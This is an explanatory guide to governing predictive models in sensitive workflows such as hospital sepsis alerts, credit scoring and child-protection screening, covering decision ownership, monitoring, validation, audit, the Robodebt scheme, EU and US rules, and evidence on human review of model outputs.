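# Governance checklist for using a model in sensitive decisions: who decides, what to monitor, how often to audit

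## What has to be settled before a model enters a sensitive workflow?

Hospitals, banks and public agencies use statistical and AI models to help decide what happens to individual people. A model takes in data about a case and returns a score, usually an estimate of how likely some event is, and staff or software act on that score. Governance means deciding who may use the score and for what purpose, who is responsible for the result, and who checks that the model still works. It matters most in a sensitive workflow, meaning one in which an error can seriously harm a person's health, money, liberty, job or rights.

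In hospitals, for example, a model that reads vital signs and laboratory results can alert a nurse to a patient who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In consumer lending, a model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer or an automatic rule grants or refuses the credit. In child protection, a model can score each report of suspected abuse or neglect, and a screener weighs the score when deciding whether to send an investigator to the family. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) similarly treats systems that influence diagnosis, eligibility or the allocation of public resources as high-impact and calls for oversight to match.

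Before launch, an organisation has to settle who owns the decision that the model helps to make, how to resolve conflicts between the model's output and an expert's judgement, what to monitor once the model is running, and how often to audit the whole arrangement. Sensible answers depend on how the model can fail and how badly.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital's emergency department treats 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500 have sepsis. The hospital has bought a model that scores every patient from 0 to 100. When a score is above a set value, called the threshold, a nurse receives an alert and examines the patient. Over a month, the model flags 800 patients, and 400 of them have sepsis.

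| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,100 | 9,200 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 400 out of 800, or 50%. The model misses the other 100 patients with sepsis, so no alert goes out for them. They make up about one in 92 of the 9,200 unflagged patients.

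Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 patients correctly (95%), but a model that never raised an alert would have the same accuracy.

Someone has to choose the threshold, because the data alone do not determine it. Suppose the hospital lowered it, and the model then flagged 1,500 patients, 450 of them with sepsis. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 30%. The nurses would catch 50 more cases but examine 650 more patients who do not have sepsis, or 13 for each extra case caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are on shift and how serious the consequences of a missed case are.

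Real sepsis models can have much lower precision. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of a model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and precision ranged from 13% to 26%. At 13%, a nurse examines nearly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The invented hospital's precision is therefore generous, though its 5% sepsis rate is ordinary, since rates in the four systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%.

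### One patient, from data to outcome

A sepsis model can only work with the data in a patient's record. Epic recommends discarding scores from version 2 of its sepsis model during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so those patients had no usable score in time. Other faults in the input are harder to notice. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that a routine update to the record system can change how it defines a variable. The model then goes on producing scores from data that no longer mean the same thing.

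The score may depend on inputs that only reflect what doctors already suspect. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. When researchers gave the model only data from before patients received treatment or tests, it did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 2 lost only a little performance in a comparable test by Wong and colleagues.

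The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a patient who scores 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Part of the gap is probably because each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a 30 may not mean the same thing in both places. A hospital that copies another's threshold therefore doesn't know what share of cases it will catch.

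If the alert does go off, a nurse has to see it, believe it and act. Half of the alerts in the invented hospital are false, which gives busy staff a reason to put off responding. Staff can also make the opposite error, automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it adequately. A doctor who sees no alert, for example, may relax about a patient who needs attention. Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography, where radiologists who relied too heavily on detection software became worse at spotting disease. The speed of the response may also matter. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another alert system at five hospitals, in which adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. The staff's response was not randomised, so the difference may partly reflect faster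 confirmation for patients whose illness was easier to recognise.

Finally, the hospital records what the man turned out to have, and it will judge the model against that record. The result depends heavily on how the hospital defines sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that a model's precision and warning time at one health system in the northeastern United States varied substantially with the definition used. The definition that Wong and colleagues used requires both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would appear in such data as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to raise an alert would count as correct.

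Successful treatment can also distort the record. If the nurse responds to the alert and early treatment prevents the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem. The unit of counting changes the result too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a precision of 14.5% when counting each hospital stay once, and about 4% when counting every prediction made during the stay. The invented hospital counts patients. A real hospital has to fix its definition and its unit before launch, or it will have no agreed figure to compare later months with.

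### Provider and deployer

A model's provider is the organisation that develops it or puts it on the market, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Epic is a provider, and the hospitals that run its sepsis alert are deployers. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

Neither the provider nor the deployer sees the whole process from data to outcome. The provider knows the model's design and training data. The deployer knows its own patients, sets the threshold, trains the nurses and keeps the records of outcomes. Many of the errors described above arise on the deployer's side. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 performed broadly in line with Epic's own test results, but Michigan and Emory could not have used figures from Epic's test sites to work out where to put the threshold.

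US bank supervisors take a similar view of bought models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies, describes it as sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor's model, have it validated and keep monitoring it, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. The guidance is not binding, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and does not cover generative AI. But it draws on fifteen years of supervisory experience with models, and its reasoning about vendors is not specific to banking.

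### Why approval before launch is not enough

Suppose the hospital tests its model thoroughly, finds 80% sensitivity and 50% precision, and approves it. Those figures apply to one version of the model, used on one population by staff with one set of habits, and all three change over time.

Hospital patients changed abruptly in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the daily share of patients setting off an Epic sepsis alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital's AI committee switched the model off that April. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, attribute the problem to the pandemic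 changing the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They may be right, but the 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards who would trigger more alerts even from a sound model. Gradual change can also make a model less accurate. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients in 2017–2019.

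Staff may change their habits for reasons unrelated to the model. Finlayson and colleagues mention that hospitals documented more sepsis after payment rules favoured that diagnosis, and that new standard order sets alter which tests doctors request and when.

The approval also has to specify the model's version. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a second, built with a different statistical method, in 2022. In August 2025, the company reported that 95 health care organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1. A committee that approved "the Epic sepsis model" without naming the version would have approved two products that differ widely in performance.

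Researchers on clinical AI largely accept this point in principle. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 reviews and concluded that no single test can establish trustworthiness, because it depends on the model's whole life in use. It also found that the reviews recommend monitoring far more consistently than they describe anyone doing it well.

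### Monitoring, validation and audit

Organisations run into problems when they substitute one kind of check on a model for another. In monitoring, the people who run a model routinely measure what it does in use. In the invented hospital, an analyst counts the alerts every week and, once the diagnoses are known, calculates how many were correct.

In validation, people independent of the model's developers test whether it is fit for its stated use. A statistician who had no part in building the model would run it on the hospital's own past patients before launch, and again when a new version arrives. The hospital could also run the model for a while with the scores hidden from clinicians.

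An audit is a periodic independent examination of the model, its use and the controls around it. The auditor checks whether the validation took place, whether anyone read the weekly counts, and whether the live system uses the threshold the hospital approved. A monitoring report can look perfect while nobody acts on it, and only an audit is likely to reveal that.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies separate these roles in a similar way. They say internal audit judges whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validation. They also expect critical review from people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Standing is easy to overlook, but an analyst who finds that precision has halved provides little control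 if they can't get a meeting with anyone in charge.

### Matching the controls to the risk

No organisation can run the full set of checks on every spreadsheet and scheduling tool. Risk tiering assigns each combination of model and use to a level, with heavier controls at higher levels. The invented hospital could use its sepsis scores to forecast next month's demand for beds, to prompt a nurse to examine a patient, or to start antibiotics automatically. These uses should have different controls, even though the software is identical.

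Control should increase as errors become more serious, harder to reverse or harder to see. An untreated infection can kill within days. A child-protection agency that wrongly separates a child from a family cannot undo the months of separation. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so wrongful refusals do not appear in its loss figures. Errors by clinical models can also be hard to see. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm in a hospital, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, observes that they mostly cannot see the AI tools involved in their care and so are less likely to report a fault in one.

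The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working groups include US health systems, developers and researchers, has produced a Risk Categorization Tool. CHAI (2026) intends version 3 for an initial sorting before purchase or launch, not as a replacement for a full assessment. The user rates a proposed system low, medium or high on several risk factors. The version 2 factors listed in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) include the consequences of failure, the breadth of potential harm, the time available to intervene if the output is wrong, and the difficulty of monitoring the output.

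A committee that considers only alerts when it rates the tool's human review factor would underestimate the system's risk. CHAI's version 2 definition makes the risk low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts, and high if no one ever does. In the invented hospital, the rating is low for the 800 flagged patients because a nurse examines each of them. Nobody reviews the model's output for the 9,200 unflagged patients, who include the 100 missed cases.

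Sources disagree about whether to combine the ratings into one score. In the playbook for its AI risk framework, NIST, the US standards institute, describes a typical approach that combines an error's impact and likelihood, often by multiplying them. (The framework is under revision, and the playbook will follow.) A single score makes a long list of models easy to rank, but it can give a rare fatal error the same rank as a frequent trivial one. Heldenberg (2026), in *CHAI's Risk Categorization Tool (v3) Scores AI on 19 Named Risk Modifiers*, reports that the tool keeps its 19 ratings separate and recommends a closer review as soon as one of them is high. This is a vendor's reading of the tool, since Heldenberg runs a company that sells AI interpreting to hospitals. Still, separate ratings seem better for sensitive workflows, where a single bad property can be enough to hurt someone.

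A risk tier is only useful if it changes what an organisation has to do. CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* describes a companion workbook of 57 yes-or-no controls for organisations taking on a new AI product. Sixteen apply to every vendor, and the rest depend on whether the product's risk is low, medium or high.

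## Who should own a decision that a model helps to make?

A rule that "the clinician always makes the final decision" leaves much of the responsibility for a model unassigned. The clinician decides what to do for one patient. Someone else chose the threshold that determines whether the clinician is alerted to that patient. Someone also keeps the model running from month to month, even if no one recalls a decision to continue using it.

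### The case, the policy and continued use

In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse examines each flagged patient and the treating doctor decides whether to start antibiotics, so the doctor owns the decision about each patient. The emergency department's clinical director owns the policy, which sets the threshold and the permitted uses of the score. The director also decides whether to keep using the model and can switch it off without asking anyone. The director reports to the chief medical officer, who can overrule the director on the policy or on whether to keep using the model, but then answers for the result instead of the director.

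This makes the clinical director the decision owner, the named person who answers for decisions staff make with the model and who can restrict or stop its use.

Mixing up the levels hides errors. Every month, 100 patients with sepsis score below the threshold. If the hospital reviewed those cases one at a time, it might well find each time that the nurse did nothing wrong, because no alert reached her, and the reviews would change nothing. Only someone who owns the policy has a reason to ask whether missing those 100 cases is acceptable to keep false alerts down to 400.

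People can also change policy without realizing they have made a decision. An IT technician who raises the threshold because nurses complain about alerts has changed the policy. So has a bed manager who starts using the scores to choose who gets an intensive-care bed. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies call it sound practice to consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original use, and to review whether the existing controls still fit.

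### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what tends to happen when nobody has settled these questions before an accident. The human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

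Her main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the filter that started the trouble had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it.

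In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be counted as the pilot's failure.

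The operators in both cases did make serious mistakes, as Elish accepts. She chose a few famous accidents and studied how press and officials talked about them, not who was legally liable. Her cases establish that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Her own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. People blamed the manufacturer. Months of inquiry had traced the fault by the time the story reached the public. People seem most likely to blame the nearest person when an accident is sudden and public and nobody has investigated it yet.

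A practical test for a decision owner follows from these cases. Elish observes that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked both the information and the authority to put things right. The Air France pilots had enough information, but very little time in which to make sense of it. And at Three Mile Island the people who could have shut the reactor down earlier would have had to bear the cost of doing so. So an owner needs authority, information, time and budget:

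- *Authority* means being able to change the threshold, narrow the use or switch the model off without asking permission.
- *Information* means seeing regular figures on what the model does, including the cases it misses, and hearing complaints from staff and patients.
- *Time* means hours in the working week set aside for the task.
- *Budget* means money for checks on the model and for the fallback process, the way the work gets done when the model is off.

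The owner of a decision also needs a budget, which is probably the easiest requirement to forget. A clinical director who is allowed to switch off a model's alert will be very reluctant to do so if there is no money for the extra nursing rounds that would replace it.

### Who passes the test?

The strongest candidate is a senior person in the part of the organisation that does the work the model supports, such as an emergency department or a bank's lending division. That person already answers for the results of the work and controls the staff who act on the scores. Choosing a threshold requires both accountability and control. In the previous section's example, lowering the threshold would catch more cases but add 700 examinations a month. If each takes ten minutes, the hospital needs about 117 more nursing hours a month. A statistician can calculate this trade-off, but the clinical director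 has the authority to find those hours or decide that they would do more good elsewhere.

A committee is the usual alternative. It can bring together a doctor, a statistician and a lawyer, and treat all the organisation's models consistently. Committees can also act fast when they have to, as the University of Michigan's did early in the pandemic. But most committees meet on a schedule, and members who share responsibility can each reasonably assume that someone else is watching the figures. It seems best to let a committee approve models and set common rules, while one named person has the power to stop each model between meetings.

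If the data-science team owned the decision, it would be judging its own work, though it usually understands the model better than anyone. It also doesn't run the service that has to deal with the errors. And a team can build a system without knowing the rules of the field it will be used in. An Australian inquiry into a disastrous welfare scheme, described below, found that the branch behind it was profoundly ignorant of social security law.

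The provider has an interest in continued sales and rarely sees what happens to the deployer's patients or customers. It also can't sensibly choose a threshold, because the right setting for Epic's model differed widely between health systems. A provider should answer for defects in its product, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did, but not for how a hospital chooses to use it.

The nurse or loan officer at the end of the process often knows more than anyone about the case at hand, but fails the test on almost everything else. The nurse sees the 800 patients whom the model flags but has no list of the 100 whom it misses. If the hospital made her the owner, she would be accountable for patients she was never shown.

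A serious objection to choosing a senior line manager as the owner is that this person may benefit from a bad model. For example, a head of collections with a savings target has good reason to like a system that finds more debts. A senior owner can also be so far from daily operations that they sign papers about a system they have never seen working. Both problems occurred in Australia. Ownership should probably still stay with the senior line manager, since any alternative owner would have less authority or information, but the people around the owner should have different incentives and be able to take disagreements to someone more senior. This conclusion rests on reasoning and case histories, not on a comparison of organisations that chose different owners.

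The table sets out the roles. Owners can delegate tasks, but not the judgement in the last column. For example, the clinical director may ask an analyst to count the missed cases but may not let the analyst decide how many are acceptable.

| Role | In the invented hospital | May decide | May not delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision owner | Clinical director of the emergency department | Threshold, permitted uses, restriction or shutdown | Answering for the results; the choice to keep the model on |
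| Model owner (answers for the model's technical condition, data feeds and versions) | Head of clinical informatics | Technical repairs; when to install an approved version | Knowing which version and threshold are live; reporting faults to the decision owner |
| Validator | Statistician outside the project team | How to test the model; whether it is fit for its stated use | The verdict on fitness, least of all to the provider |
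| Internal auditor | Hospital's internal audit department | What to examine; whether the controls work | The audit opinion |
| Front-line expert | Examining nurse and treating doctor | What to do for the individual patient | Professional judgement about that patient |
| Provider | Company that sells the model | Design, training data, new versions to offer | Correcting defects; warning customers about known faults |

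A small clinic will not have six people for six roles. Combining some roles does little harm. For example, the decision owner in a two-doctor practice may also be the front-line expert. But having a model owner validate their own model, or an auditor also run the monitoring, removes a check. An organisation too small to separate those roles can hire an outside validator or share one with similar organisations.

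### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It used fixed arithmetic rather than a learned model. The system compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the two disagreed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and recalculated the benefits.

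Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their A$13,000 in earnings, averaged over 26 fortnights, is A$500 a fortnight. The person would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and could receive a demand for repayment despite having declared everything correctly.

The following figures come from the overview chapter of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Under the old system, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion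 in debts.

In most cases, nobody in the department made a decision. The designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible, and the recipient had to disprove the debt. This sometimes required payslips that were five years old, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months.

The Department of Human Services built and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. In 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful, because the legislation tied benefits to what a person actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

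According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an official in the delivery department deliberately misled the policy department by claiming that the scheme would not involve averaging. The Royal Commission had not found it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed. The disagreement matters less for ownership than it might seem, because whatever the policy department's officials believed, they did not make sure that the running system matched the assurance. The Anti-Corruption Commission lists that failure among the causes of the later misconduct.

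Nobody effectively owned the decision to keep using the scheme either. In December 2016 and January 2017 the press widely reported cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the rule for everyone else, treating a fault in the policy as a fault in individual cases. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The scheme's reliance on averaging ended in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning and two months after the Solicitor-General confirmed it.

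This was partly a failure of honesty, which clearer roles alone might not have prevented. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the other department and one by misleading the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four. But it also listed as contributing causes a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure on staff from above and the failure to involve the delivery department's own lawyers properly. It considered that the scheme would very likely not have gone ahead in that form if someone had obtained competent independent legal advice before Cabinet saw it. Having someone with no stake in the project check the live system also makes a deception harder to keep up.

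The minister who brought the proposal forward had plenty of authority, but the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he relied on his departments to tell him whether it needed legislation. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission placed ultimate responsibility on ministers of the former government. These positions are compatible, because a person can be formally responsible for a decision without having had the information or the time to own it in practice. Organisations should avoid assigning ownership to people in that position.

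Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would suit any organisation that automates decisions. It called for management to have a process for reviewing and answering what front-line staff report. It also said that the two agencies involved should disclose legal advice to each other wherever their work overlaps, and that an agency that receives draft legal advice should have it finalised within three months or record why not. The last rule is modest, but it would have forced someone in 2018 to take responsibility, on record, for continuing the scheme.

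### What the rules require

US bank supervisors would not count Robodebt as a model, because their 2026 guidance excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably excludes fixed arithmetic too. An organisation that assigns owners only to systems that meet these definitions could therefore repeat Robodebt without breaching its own policy. It is safer to start from the decision and identify what influences it.

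Within its scope, the US guidance asks banks to name the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also ask banks to address conflicts of interest, such as when the teams that build and validate models have different incentives. The agencies call independent criticism that can get a model changed "effective challenge". It depends on the expertise, independence and standing described in the previous section. They add that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. This helps smaller organisations, although a reviewer who reports to the developer's boss may find it hard to stay rigorous.

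The guidance leaves each bank to decide who holds which role, and it has little force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the guidance, confirms that banks will not face supervisory criticism simply for departing from it. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. A bank can still face action if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

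European law is firmer but comes later. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The article doesn't define "support", which could be read to include time and money. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use in some circumstances, so someone must be able to do that.

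A hospital could probably satisfy the oversight requirement in Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act by training nurses to question alerts and giving them authority to disregard one, even if nobody was responsible for the threshold that triggers the alerts. Article 27 comes closer to requiring an owner. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe the arrangements for internal governance and complaints if a risk materialises, which would be difficult to do honestly without naming an owner.

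Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the timetable. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unmodified. High-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. A sepsis alert would probably belong in that group if it counts as a medical device.

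A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that bought software to plan shifts and then used it to choose whom to dismiss would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to supply documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. New uses should therefore need the decision owner's approval, since one of them could change the organisation's legal position.

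Data protection law may also place the decision at a different step from the one the organisation expected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

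The test is therefore what people do with a score, whatever the procedure manual calls it. If loan officers refuse nearly everyone who scores below a certain number, their signature may not make the decision a human one. In February 2025 the Court went further in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so a deployer should check which text is in force before relying on either ruling.

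### When the model comes from a provider

A deployer that buys a model still has to do everything in its own rows of the table, and it needs the provider's cooperation for much of this work. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. This requirement doesn't cover the provider's contract with the deployer, so the deployer has to negotiate for what it needs. In US health care, CHAI (2026) published governance playbooks in May that cover eight areas, including third-party management and organisational structure. They are meant to help hospitals work towards a planned voluntary certification.

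The deployer first needs performance data that it can use locally. The invented hospital should ask for results by version and type of site, along with the definition of sepsis used to produce them. It should also have access to every patient's raw score, including scores below the alert threshold. If the product records only alerts, nobody can work out which patients it missed or how a different threshold would have changed the results. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control, so the contract should give the hospital that control.

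The contract should also require the provider to announce changes early enough for the validator to test the new version on records of the hospital's own past patients before it takes effect. The model owner should have the right to postpone the update, because notice is of limited use without it. The provider should also report faults found at other customers, because it may learn of a fault at one hospital months before the same fault harms a patient at another.

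Audit rights matter most when the provider keeps its code or training data secret. The hospital's validator can still learn a great deal by running test cases through the model and comparing its outputs with known outcomes, unless the contract forbids it. Some contracts may also need to let the deployer publish the results or share them, for instance with a regulator or a patient who asks for an explanation. A deployer that pays outside experts to examine a system should make sure it receives their report. During Robodebt, the government hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme but never took delivery of the critical report the firm prepared.

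Finally, the decision owner must be able to stop using the model. The contract should let the hospital suspend the alert at any time without a penalty or minimum usage fee, end the agreement if performance falls below a stated level, and take its scores and logs in a usable format when it leaves. Giving up these terms weakens the decision owner's authority and budget from the start.

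## Does review by a human expert make the decisions better?

Most rules on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch the model's errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how many of these rules let a government use an algorithm as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision. Lawmakers have relied heavily on this safeguard without checking closely whether it works.

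In the invented hospital, the nurse can dismiss the model's false alarms, but she never sees the 100 cases it missed, so reviewing alerts can't raise sensitivity, however good she is. Suppose she rightly dismisses 360 of the 400 false alarms and wrongly dismisses 20 of the 400 real cases. Precision rises from 50% to about 90%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%.

Whether review helps also depends on what it is compared with. A nurse with a model may do better than a nurse alone and still do worse than the model alone.

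### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured performance on a task by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. The division makes results measured on different scales comparable.

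People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer usually does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

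For a deployer, the average matters less than whether people or the AI do the task better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). One set of experiments found both results using the same procedure on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits the pattern, though the meta-analysis didn't test it directly.

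A deployer should therefore compare its experts with the model on the same past cases before deciding what the review is for. Few seem to do this. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro warns that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current arrangements work.

The meta-analysis has important limits. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals. It left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, and it covered only the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure. The systems are also old, since the search for studies ended in June 2023. As models improve, human review should reduce accuracy on more tasks, but these experiments don't show how large the loss would be with a current system.

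The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (g = -0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

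The gap between people with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its output. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people received feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never learns that it was wrong. But the gain is based on only 24 effect sizes, and no experiment randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the papers with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways.

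Giving reviewers feedback takes so little effort that a deployer needn't wait for better evidence before doing it. The hypothetical hospital could send each nurse the final diagnosis of every patient whose alert she dismissed. A bank can tell its loan officers how a loan turned out only if they approved it.

### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial on real cases in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A team reads the report aloud, and then one member looks up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score ranks the child's chance of being taken into foster care within two years, based mostly on the household's past contact with the agency. The team then discusses the case until it agrees.

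Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores available or hidden. Teams did not have to use the scores, but their notes record them in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available. Grimon and Mills then tracked hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment.

An index combining six kinds of visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, but this difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower, but the researchers had not registered that test in advance. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals to foster care. The tool probably did reduce harm, but one trial in one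 county is not enough to be sure.

The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so following the score does not explain their results. But when teams could see the score, the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than uninvestigated children in the control group, which suggests the teams had become better at telling who was safe. Their notes also referred more often to family structure and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just reported.

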